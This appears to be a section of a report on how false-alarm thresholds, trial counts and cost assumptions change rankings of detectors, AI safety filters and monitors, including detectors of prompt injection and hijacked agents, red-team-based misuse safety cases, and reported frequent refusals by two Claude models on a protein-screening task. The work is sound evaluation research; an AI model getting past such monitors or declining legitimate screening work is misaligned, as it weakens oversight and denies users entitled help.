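*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight fault detectors on an AI controller landing a simulated spacecraft. It covered nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, with 20 runs of each. For eight of the nine, the detector with the highest AUC also had the lowest FPR at a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty moments. For the ninth, different detectors ranked first on the two measures, but their FPRs, 88% and 76%, were both too high to be useful.

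The table lists these results with two from earlier sections. The counts for the first and third rows come from the per-system averages in the papers.

| Study | What changed | Comparisons | Changes of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarage and colleagues | Cut-off from 0 to 0.3 | 55 pairs of models | 4 |
| Al-Masud and colleagues | From AUC to specificity at 80% recall | 28 pairs of models | 0 |
| Mittag and colleagues | From AUC to FPR at 95% recall | 28 pairs of detectors | 1 |
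| METR | From 50% to 80% reliability | 15 pairs of agents | 1 |
| Chegini and colleagues, trained safety filter | False-alarm limit from 1% to 5% | 9 datasets | 2 |

In the first four rows, six of 126 pairs change order, or about one in twenty. This share isn't an estimate for AI systems in general, because these studies include many pairs that are too far apart for any plausible change of threshold to reverse, such as glm-5 and Qwen3-235B, with rates of 14% and 73%. Someone choosing between the two best products on a list is comparing a much closer pair.

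The first three studies also never imposed a strict limit on false alarms. Requiring 80% or 95% recall usually puts the threshold in the part of the ROC curve that contributes most to AUC, so the rankings should be expected to agree with AUC. The binormal filters A and B from the section on detectors would have passed the heart-trace check, because at 80% recall A has an FPR of 18% and B has 21%, which matches their order by AUC. Yet B is far better when the FPR is limited to 1%.

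Even in the spacecraft study, a different threshold rule greatly changed how the detectors compared. The detector with the best average AUC was the slowest to raise an alarm at its own threshold, taking an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334. The runner-up by AUC took 49. The slow detector's threshold was the highest score it gave any fault-free validation data, while most of the others used a high percentile.

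### Why published reversals may be over-represented

Two equally good systems will often appear to switch rank when the error limit changes. Suppose two filters each catch 40% of harmful messages at a strict limit and 63% at a loose one, and make unrelated mistakes. Even with the right thresholds known in advance, a test will rank them in opposite orders at the two limits about 28% of the time. The chance is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the results at the two limits, here about 0.63. A larger test doesn't reduce this chance, because the filters are equally good at both limits.

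Researchers who compare many systems on many datasets will therefore see some reversals by chance, and a reversal is more interesting to report than an unchanged order. But researchers can also have an incentive to report that rankings are stable. Kumarage et al. and Al-Masud et al. both published their checks in appendices that support a cut-off or measure they had already chosen.

### How many trials a strict limit needs

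Strict limits are where rankings are most in doubt, and they are also the hardest to test, because failures are rare there. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of such a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A filter that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. Showing that it meets a 1% limit takes 299 harmless messages without a false alarm, and showing that it meets a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

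An upper bound on an error rate can be far too low if the trials are not independent. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a biosecurity screen for AI-written genome-editing plans, and the screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are treated as independent, the upper bound on the rate of refusing legitimate plans is 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 of them came from a single template with only the gene's name changed. Counting each template as one trial (n = 3) raises the exact bound to 63.2%. The paper reports both bounds and claims no guarantee for real use.

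Ranking two systems takes many more trials than showing that one of them meets a limit. If their failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and each gets n trials, the measured difference has a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

A test at the usual 5% significance level needs a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To reach that 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

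n = 2.80² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per system.

| True failure rates | Trials per system | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 42,700 | 427 and 512 |

Distinguishing a rare failure rate from one twice as high requires about 23 failures from the better system, however rare they are. Making the limit ten times stricter therefore requires about ten times as many trials. Importance sampling can reduce this number for models whose weights are available. Systems with similar failure rates are much harder to tell apart, as the last row shows, and their rankings are also the most likely to reverse.

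Testing both systems on the same items means fewer items are needed if the systems tend to fail on the same ones. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the best case is that the worse system fails on every item the better one fails on, plus as many again. About 800 items are then enough.

### A 1% limit that rests on four records

A false-alarm limit adds another source of error because the tester must use harmless cases to set the threshold. In one part of BioFirewall's evaluation, Ali and colleagues used 482 safe stand-ins for dangerous proteins and 362 harmless sequences to test a classifier that flags protein sequences resembling toxins. Each false alarm among the 362 adds 0.276 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so no threshold gives a rate of exactly 1%. The nearest possible rate is 1.105%, with four false alarms, but a strict 1% limit allows only three (0.829%).

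The classifier caught 72% of the stand-ins with four false alarms and 71% with three, so choosing three or four makes little difference here. The small number of records, however, leaves both the false positive rate (FPR) and recall uncertain. If the sequences were independent, four false alarms in 362 would be compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.8%. The paper's 95% interval for the classifier's recall runs from 43% to 89%. On a subset with 100 of the harmless sequences, recall at exactly one false alarm was 63%.

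The same data also show that a test can measure AUC much more precisely than recall at a strict limit. The researchers trained a version of the classifier to ignore how often each amino acid occurs, to check that it was recognizing what proteins do. Its AUC was 0.985 (interval 0.973 to 0.993), and its recall with four false alarms was 54% (interval 2% to 91%). They had decided beforehand to claim an advantage at this limit only if the interval excluded 56%, the recall of a simple model that uses only amino acid frequencies. The interval included 56%, so they did not claim an advantage.

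A looser limit would make the threshold more certain but the comparison less useful. At an FPR of 37.6%, about 136 harmless sequences lie above the threshold, which is plenty to estimate it reliably, but any reasonable classifier catches nearly all the stand-ins.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

Even a threshold set on plenty of data can give a different error rate on other data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studied DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares an AI agent's reply with the documents the agent retrieved. Close similarity may mean the agent is passing on a malicious instruction, but it may also mean a user asked the agent to quote a document. Xiao chose thresholds that allowed at most three false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, and these thresholds produced none.

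Xiao then applied the same thresholds to 192 new legitimate replies from each model, generated with different request templates and document formats. DonkeyRail flagged 15 replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). The original replies came from only 24 templates, and the 3/n rule with n = 24 gives a bound of about 12%. Luna's rate is below that bound, so chance might explain it, but chance is unlikely to explain Sol's. When the old and new replies shared templates in an earlier test, the stricter threshold raised no false alarms.

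This can create a false reversal. Suppose two filters each had a 1% FPR on the developer's data, but with the same thresholds on a customer's data, one has 2% and the other 20%. The second may look better at catching harmful messages only because it flags more of everything. The customer has to measure both error rates again before comparing the filters.

Resetting the thresholds corrects the false-alarm rate but not the recall. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors of tampering with industrial equipment on a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test facility, with a 0.1% false-alarm limit for each detector in both places. When the tampering was a slow drift in sensor readings, the better of two neural network detectors flagged 100% of the altered readings at the simulated plant and 10% at the real facility.

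The ranking carried over somewhat better than the detection rates. At the 0.1% limit, about 22% of detector pairs changed order between the two places. The rankings agreed even less across different kinds of tampering at the same place. So a ranking made at the right limit can still fail if the test used the wrong kind of attack.

### Rates that the code gets wrong

Code that reports error rates can also be wrong. Xiao checked 21 published configurations of similarity classifiers, including DonkeyRail. The public code estimated the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating linearly between the two nearest thresholds on the ROC curve. Xiao instead counted the harmless cases that scored at least 0.5. Counting changed the FPR for 19 of the 21 configurations, and at least one of the two error rates for all 21.

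The largest error was for a classifier that asks a single yes-or-no question about a text and so can give only two scores. Any threshold between those scores produces the same verdicts, so the true FPR at 0.5 was 1.5% (23 false alarms in 1,500 cases). The code reported 50.0% because the straight line runs from 1.5% at the higher score to 100% at the lower one, and is about halfway between them at 0.5.

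This mistake also changed a ranking. The reported FPR is 50.0% for the single-question classifier and 2.2% for the one that combines three measures of similarity. Counting false alarms directly gives 1.5% and 1.9%, which puts the single-question classifier slightly ahead. The mistake doesn't affect AUC, so checking AUC wouldn't reveal it.

Blakely avoided the same problem by treating the ROC curve as a staircase and using only its corners, the points that a real threshold can reach. One of the 11 detectors gave only about 11 different scores to about 11,500 normal readings, so it had essentially one usable point at strict limits, and Blakely left it out of the rankings there.

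Testers also have to decide how to score missing verdicts. Ali and colleagues asked Claude models to screen the same protein sequences, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, often declined to answer. Excluding those cases, recall is 28% for Opus and 2% for Sonnet. Counting each refusal as a warning raises recall to 83% for both models, but the false positive rate is then 8% for Opus and 38% for Sonnet.

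### How to support a claim that two systems reverse

A tester who wants to show a real reversal can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the two systems and the tolerated error rates before seeing any results. Blakely did this for the false-alarm limit, after working out how many false alarms a day it would allow.
2. Set each system's threshold on separate data that resembles the data it will meet in use. Run both systems on the same test items, count the errors directly, and check that both systems stay within the limit.
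3. Calculate the number of trials needed at the strictest limit. Count independent units, such as templates or families of related proteins, when items resemble each other.
4. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling those units. Keep both systems' results on each unit together, at every limit. If the thresholds come from the test data, set them again in every resample, as Ali and colleagues did. Otherwise, the interval leaves out the error in placing them.
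5. Claim a reversal only if the interval for the difference between the systems is entirely above zero at one limit and entirely below zero at another. Ordinary 95% intervals are enough for two limits chosen in advance, because both conditions must hold. Searching the whole curve for a crossing requires a joint band over the whole range, like the one Yang used.

Confirming a reversal takes more data than ranking the systems at one error limit because the test has to detect two differences, one at each limit. If it has an 80% chance of detecting each difference and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising that to 80% takes about 30% more trials. An operator who already knows which limit applies can skip looser limits and use all the trials to compare the systems at that one.

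## Deriving a threshold from costs, base rates and exposure

An operator can work out which false-alarm limit to use from three numbers: the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate, π), the cost of letting a harmful request through (c_miss) and the cost of flagging a harmless one (c_alarm). The expected cost per request is

π·c_miss·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·c_alarm·FPR

The first term is the cost of misses and the second is the cost of false alarms. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to read this formula off an ROC plot. Two operating points have the same expected cost if the line through them has the slope

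(1 − π)·c_alarm/(π·c_miss)

This slope is how many points of TPR an operator must gain to justify one more point of FPR. In Provost and Fawcett's example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the slope is 5, which favors a strict threshold. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, which favors a loose one.

### The cost of a miss decides which detector to certify

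The ROC curves of the binormal detectors A and B cross at an FPR of 15.9%, with B better at stricter limits and A better at looser ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, a false alarm costs 1 (perhaps a minute of a reviewer's time), and a miss costs 100. Lines of equal expected cost on the ROC plot then have a slope of about 10. At a 1% FPR, handling 1,000 requests costs about 100 with A and 74 with B. Running no filter would also cost 100, so A saves nothing, and no other threshold on A does better.

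If a miss costs 10,000, the slope is only 0.1. At a 30% FPR, 1,000 requests cost about 1,090 with A and 1,700 with B. A is now better, but a 30% FPR is still too strict for either detector, because flagging every request would cost only 999. The table shows the lowest cost each detector can reach when the operator can choose any threshold.

| Cost of a miss | A: best FPR | A: cost per 1,000 requests | B: best FPR | B: cost per 1,000 requests |
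|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% (off) | 100 | 1.2% | 74 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 367 | 16% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 633 | 82% | 947 |

The two detectors tie when a miss is about 700 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who certifies B for this traffic therefore implies that a miss is less bad than that.

When harm is rare, the slope depends almost entirely on π multiplied by c_miss, so a tenfold error in the base rate shifts the choice as much as a tenfold error in the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 100, A is the better detector when more than about one request in 140 is harmful. A company could reasonably use B for a general chatbot and A for a service that attracts many attackers.

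### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. At a 1% FPR, B correctly flags 36 requests and wrongly flags 999, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 3.5%. People who overlook how the rarity of harmful requests lowers precision commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins.

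*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.879 for one detector of AI agents that attackers have taken over. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, the detector raises 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs are attacks. If 0.1% of runs are attacks, 0.4% of its alerts are true.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision is 11.7% if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% if they are all hard to tell from attacks.

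A required precision translates directly into a false-alarm limit:

FPR = TPR · π/(1 − π) · (1 − precision)/precision

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that try to predict harmful behavior, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and has a precision of at least 70%. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, based on the share of malicious queries in real use. A monitor that misses exactly 25% can then have a false positive rate of at most 2.8%. If only one case in 1,000 were harmful, the limit would be 0.03%. None of the monitors tested had the balance of misses and precision that the paper considers necessary for real use.

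Low precision isn't always a reason to reject a detector, though. B raises 28 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, which is worthwhile if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The same point affects the ranking in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high. According to the paper, this reverses the practical reading of its main comparison. But those figures also imply that the ensemble catches about 6% more of the synthetic images, so it is still the better choice if a miss is more than roughly 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

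### Attempt budgets from threat models

A tester can derive an attempt budget from how many times an attacker can try before the operator stops them. Suppose a service uses B at a 1% FPR to block requests and closes an account after three flags. An attacker keeps rewording a harmful request, and B has a 36% chance of flagging each version. On average, the attacker sends 8.4 requests before losing the account, and about five of them reach the model. An attacker with ten accounts would get about 54 requests through.

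The safety ranking of the two invented models in the section on rare harmful outputs flips at about 20 tries. The model that fails rarely on every prompt is safer than the one with a few weak spots if the attacker has one account, but less safe if the attacker has ten.

Closing accounts quickly also harms innocent people. If B's false alarms are independent, 8% of ordinary users will get three flags within their first 100 requests. Raising the limit to six flags reduces the share who reach it to 0.05%, but doubles the attacker's number of tries. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in detecting hackers. Acting on every signal is wasteful because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper therefore studies rules for how long to wait before responding.

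A count of attempts leaves out how long each one takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure the attacker's effort in time and convert it into expected harm:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer doesn't ban the team's accounts, but adds the time that each ban would have cost, using a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account.
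3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long people persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time.
4. The developer calculates the annual risk, a·D·∫p(t)f(t)dt, where p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t and f(t) is the distribution of persistence. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system, and releases the system only if the difference is below a chosen limit.

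For example, suppose an attacker would need 30 days to get all the necessary answers if there were no safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards are very effective if most attackers give up within two months, but much less effective if most persist for a year.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that such an argument is hard to make for threats where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. The model's main advantage for comparing systems is that anyone who disagrees with a budget can see which assumption to dispute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions.

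The choice of query budget can change the verdict on a defense. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a defense against people who copy a model by training another on its answers. The defense lowers the copy's accuracy by 40% under one query budget but by only a few percent under a larger one. It also makes answers worse for legitimate users. The paper argues that an attacker has no reason to accept a stricter query budget than a legitimate user, so testers who know little else about the attacker can reasonably use the legitimate user's budget as a minimum.

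### Failure rates from daily use

For an agent, the operator can start from the number of harmful failures that is acceptable in a year:

allowed failure rate = acceptable harms per year/(uses per year × share of failures that cause harm)

Suppose an agent processes 2,000 payments a day, and one failure in 50 sends money that the company can't recover. If the company accepts 12 such losses a year, the agent may fail on at most 0.08% of payments. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 3,650 independent payments without a failure. If the company grows to 20,000 payments a day and still accepts only 12 losses a year, the limit becomes ten times stricter for the same agent. A certificate based on such a limit should state the assumed payment volume.

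The time needed to repair failures also determines how often an agent must succeed. Suppose checking an agent's work takes an eighth of the time a person would need to do the task. If the person only has to do the task themselves when the agent fails, the agent saves time on average when it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. If repairing the damage takes another four times the length of the task, the agent must succeed more than 82.5% of the time. METR's curves for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cross at a 73% success rate, which lies between these two thresholds. If the difference between their slopes is real, a company with the lower threshold can delegate longer tasks to Opus, while one with the higher threshold can delegate longer tasks to Gemini.

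Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm without specifying what the probability refers to. For the same system, the chance that one interaction causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one does so during a year is high.

Exposure also differs between kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Refusal rates were similar for sexual content and for violence and extremism, but requests for sexual content were estimated to be about ten times as common. An operator would still have to multiply the result by the harm each answer does.

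Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, apply the same reasoning to automatic braking. They weight the failure rate in each driving condition by how often a car meets that condition, and require the total to stay within a limit. For example, suppose the limit is 10 failures per million hours:

| Condition | Share of hours | Failures per million hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
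|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The total is 8, so the system passes. If drivers drove with scratched lenses 1% of the time, the total would be 17 and the same system would fail. These weights suit the accidents that Levy and Perl's method covers, but not attackers, who can pick the condition in which a system fails most often.

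For their braking example, Levy and Perl adopt the aviation industry's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Showing directly that a system meets this limit would take about three billion hours without a failure. They propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more than 10^18 samples for a margin of error of one in a billion. Nobody can run tests this large, so the limit is of little use for ranking two systems.

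### When the costs are unknown or disputed

Suppose everyone agrees that a false alarm costs 1, but estimates of the cost of a miss range from 100 to 10,000. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the choice between A and B depends on how the operator deals with that disagreement.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Best at one fixed point, a 1% FPR | B |
| Best everywhere in a band from 0.1% to 10% FPR | B |
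| Best everywhere in a band from 1% to 30% FPR | Neither |
| Publish both full curves | Left to the reader |
| Lowest average cost, if 100 and 10,000 are equally likely | A (about 370, against 510 for B) |
| Least worst regret | A (26, against 314 for B) |
| Highest net benefit | B if a miss costs less than about 700, A if it costs more |

Comparing two detectors at a single tolerated error rate always produces a ranking, but it doesn't show whether their curves cross. Comparing them over a range of rates shows a crossing only if it falls within that range, and then neither detector wins. That result makes sense if every rate in the range is plausible, because neither detector is right for everyone.

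Averaging identifies a winner even when the curves cross, but someone has to choose the weights. Here B wins only if the operator is more than 92% sure that the lower cost is correct. Flores, Schiff and colleagues suggest averaging evenly over a plausible range of cost ratios in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), because people can name the ends of a range more easily than they can describe a distribution.

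The researchers tried this on models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines differ on whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one trained around a 2% threshold. Over all cost ratios, the specialized model had the highest average cost, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the range the guidelines cover, it had the lowest, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662, and it still had the lowest when they moved the ends of that range moderately.

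Regret in the table is the extra cost of having picked the wrong detector. Detector A costs 26 more per 1,000 requests than B if a miss costs 100, but 314 less if a miss costs 10,000. The largest regret is therefore 26 with A and 314 with B, so choosing A limits the worst regret, whatever the probability of each miss cost.

A less obvious weakness of this rule is that its answer can depend on the unit of cost. Suppose the operator knows the cost of a miss but is unsure of the cost of a false alarm. Measured in misses, the regret is at most 0.26 from choosing A and at most 0.031 from choosing B, so the rule now favors B. Averaging over uncertain costs has the same problem. People should state both costs in a concrete unit, such as money or hours of work, before they use either rule.

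### Decision curves

Medical researchers have a well-developed way of showing how a choice depends on costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the threshold probability, the chance of disease at which a patient would want treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a threshold probability t and n patients,

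net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n)·t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) is also the penalty for wrong answers in the proposed tests of question answering. A decision curve plots net benefit against t, alongside that of treating everyone and of treating nobody.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical test that finds 40% of serious prostate cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. One man in ten has such a cancer, so among 1,000 men the test finds 40 cancers and causes 90 unnecessary biopsies. At a 10% threshold, nine unnecessary biopsies count as much as one cancer found, so the test has a net benefit equivalent to finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. A biopsy for every man finds 100 cancers but causes 900 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. At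 a 5% threshold, the net benefit is about 35 for the test and about 53 for a biopsy for every man. The ranking of the two policies reverses at a threshold of about 7%.

If the best option changes within the plausible range of thresholds, Vickers and colleagues usually conclude that the model's benefit is unproven or that the model is useful only for people with particular preferences. They warn against looking for the range where a model does well and then recommending that range. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose thresholds before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patients, and to expect that no single threshold will suit everyone.

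Net benefit also penalizes a model whose stated probabilities are wrong. If a model's probabilities are all ten times too low, its AUC doesn't change, but a patient with a 40% risk hears 4% and may refuse a biopsy. AI detectors rarely output a trustworthy probability of harm, so an operator has to calibrate the scores before plotting a decision curve.

### Objections to a published threshold

Developers will tune their systems to any threshold that a regulator publishes. The specialized breast cancer model improved in the range that mattered to doctors but got worse overall. Such tuning is useful if the published threshold matches how people use the system, but it can leave customers worse off if it doesn't. Suppose a company replaces A with B because of certification at a 1% FPR. A customer for whom a miss costs 10,000 would then pay at least 947 per 1,000 requests, when A could have cost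 633.

Testing over a band of thresholds gives developers less reason to tune a system to a single threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would also discourage this, but buyers would not know what the certificate meant. Keeping the test items secret seems better. If a developer tries ten equally good versions on the same items, and each result has a standard error of five points, the best will on average score nearly eight points above its true level, an advantage that disappears when it is tested on new items.

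Providers can also tune the definitions, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider that assumes a harm has zero probability until it happens has an incentive to collect little data. A regulator can reverse this incentive by using the upper bound on the failure rate, which stays high until the provider has run many trials.

Publishing the full curve avoids favoring one threshold, but a regulator still has to approve or reject a system. It could require a minimum true positive rate at several false positive rates and publish the rest of the curve for buyers with other needs. Provost and Fawcett keep every classifier that is best under some conditions, but the operator still has to choose among them when the costs become known.

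The hardest objection is that the costs fall on different people. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between the two errors as subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. But in medicine the same patient usually bears both errors and can help choose the threshold. With a chatbot's filter, the victim of a harmful answer may never have used the service, while the people whose harmless requests are blocked are mostly customers. If a miss costs the company 100 and society 10,000, the company will choose B at a 1.2% FPR. The cost to society is then about 6,250 per 1,000 requests, roughly ten times the cost with A at its best threshold.

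Levy and Perl therefore want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. Gasiola and colleagues also regard the choice of method as political. They argue that in the EU AI Act, the severity of a harm comes before its likelihood. Under an expected-cost calculation, an extremely severe but very unlikely harm could count as a minimal risk.

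A political choice of limit can still imply a specific trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a regulator sets a 1% limit for B when one request in 1,000 is harmful. The slope of B's curve at that point implies that this limit is best only if a miss is about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. People who might be harmed by a miss and people whose harmless requests the filter would block can then argue about that number.

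## What regulators and laboratories fix, publish and certify

Anyone who certifies a system or publishes its error rates has to decide which quantity to hold fixed and how many error limits to report. A buyer can detect a reversal in ranking only by comparing both systems on the same test data at two or more limits. Some older fields publish such results, but most AI developers don't.

### Login by face or fingerprint

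NIST's rules for biometric login limit the false match rate, and NIST has changed the limit over time. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that a 2016 draft asked for both a false match rate and an equal error rate of 1 in 1,000 or better. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false rejection rates are equal. A system that met both conditions could hold false matches to 1 in 1,000 while rejecting at most 1 in 1,000 rightful users.

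The current limit on false matches, one in 10,000, is ten times stricter than before. The recommended limit on false rejections, 5%, is 50 times looser and is no longer tied to an equal error rate. According to Biometric Update, NIST tightened the false match limit because the technology had improved and because it wanted to match other standards, such as the certification program of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group.

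A change like this can reverse which of two products looks acceptable, as two invented scanners show.

| Scanner | Equal error rate | Rightful users rejected at 1 false match in 10,000 | Meets the 2016 draft | Meets the current rule and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.08% | 8% | yes | no |
| D | 0.5% | 2% | no | yes |

NIST considers it infeasible to set a separate threshold for each demographic group, so the group with the most false matches determines the threshold for everyone. For impostors who use fakes, such as photographs, NIST recommends an acceptance rate below 7%, which is 700 times the limit for impostors who don't. A scanner that ranks first against impostors without fakes may not rank first against those who use them.

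The Kantara Initiative certifies login services against these rules and has published criteria for the latest version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. A pass doesn't show whether two scanners would swap ranks at a stricter error limit.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

In its tests of face recognition algorithms that search a database, NIST plots each algorithm's rate of missed matches against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. The result is an ROC curve turned upside down. Buyers can use these plots to compare two algorithms at the false positive rate they plan to use and see whether the curves cross.

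The headline rankings still depend on a single false match rate. According to Biometric Update, more than 350 algorithms have entered the test that compares one photograph with another, and its default rate is one in a million, a hundred times stricter than the login rule. At that rate, Iris ID's algorithm missed 1.08% of true matches in its best category, where it ranked 112th. A bank that needs one false match in 10,000 should look up the results at that rate instead of using the default ranking.

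NIST fixes an error rate because raw scores aren't comparable across algorithms. Slides by NIST's Grother show how different algorithms scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's 2024 algorithm gave 6,804 and Paravision's 2025 algorithm gave 0.41. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. An algorithm that NEC submitted in 2014 gave 0.56, which is higher than Paravision's score, but about one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high on NEC's algorithm. According to the slides, the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy".

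Some owners use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes investigation, where a person looks through the best candidates however low their scores, from identification, where only candidates above a threshold count. In at least 5% of images, the algorithms often put the right person first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones. An algorithm can therefore do almost perfectly in an investigation and much worse when its scores must pass a threshold. The report says NIST recommends no product, so buyers have to decide which use applies to them.

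### Medical AI

Medical regulators usually judge a system at one fixed operating point instead of across a whole curve. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which checks images for eye damage caused by diabetes without a doctor reading them. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), the preset targets were to catch 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear 82.5% of those without it. The system caught 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%.

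The FDA later cleared a competitor, EyeArt. In a trial by Ipp and colleagues (2021), it caught 95.5% of patients with the disease and correctly gave a negative result to 85.0% of those without it. EyeArt catches 8.3 percentage points more of the patients with the disease than the earlier system, and wrongly flags 5.7 points more of those without it. Under the formula in the previous section, if one patient in five has the disease, EyeArt is better when a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If one patient in 20 has it, a miss must be more than about 13 times as bad.

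These figures don't show whether the curves cross, because each trial gives one operating point. With a looser threshold, IDx-DR might or might not match EyeArt. The trials also enrolled different patients, which may explain part of the difference.

### A police threshold that went up and came down again

UK police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for people who resemble a suspect. They used version 5.5 of an algorithm from the company Cognitec for these searches. The dispute over the searches' threshold is one of the best documented of its kind because the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test.

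The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, and the laboratory counted how often the algorithm found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any result above the threshold was a false positive.

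| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all searches | False positives, Black women | False positives, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Whether a stricter threshold makes the system fairer depends on how one measures the gap. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the difference between Black and White women from 57 percentage points to 10, but increases the ratio from about 5 to about 100. People on opposite sides of the dispute could each cite one of these figures correctly. For somebody in the database, the chance of becoming a suspect by mistake matters more than the ratio, and a stricter threshold lowers that chance for every group.

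The ranking of groups also changes with the threshold. At 0.90, the algorithm finds 91.3% of true matches for White people and 86.9% for Black people, a statistically significant difference. At 0.80, it finds 98.7% for White people and 99.2% for Black people, but the laboratory did not test whether this half-point gap could be due to chance. Asian women have more false positives than Asian men at 0.70 (48.0% and 38.6%) but fewer at 0.80 (3.0% and 5.3%), though the difference at 0.80 is not significant. Readers of a report that covers only one threshold could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which group is worse off at another.

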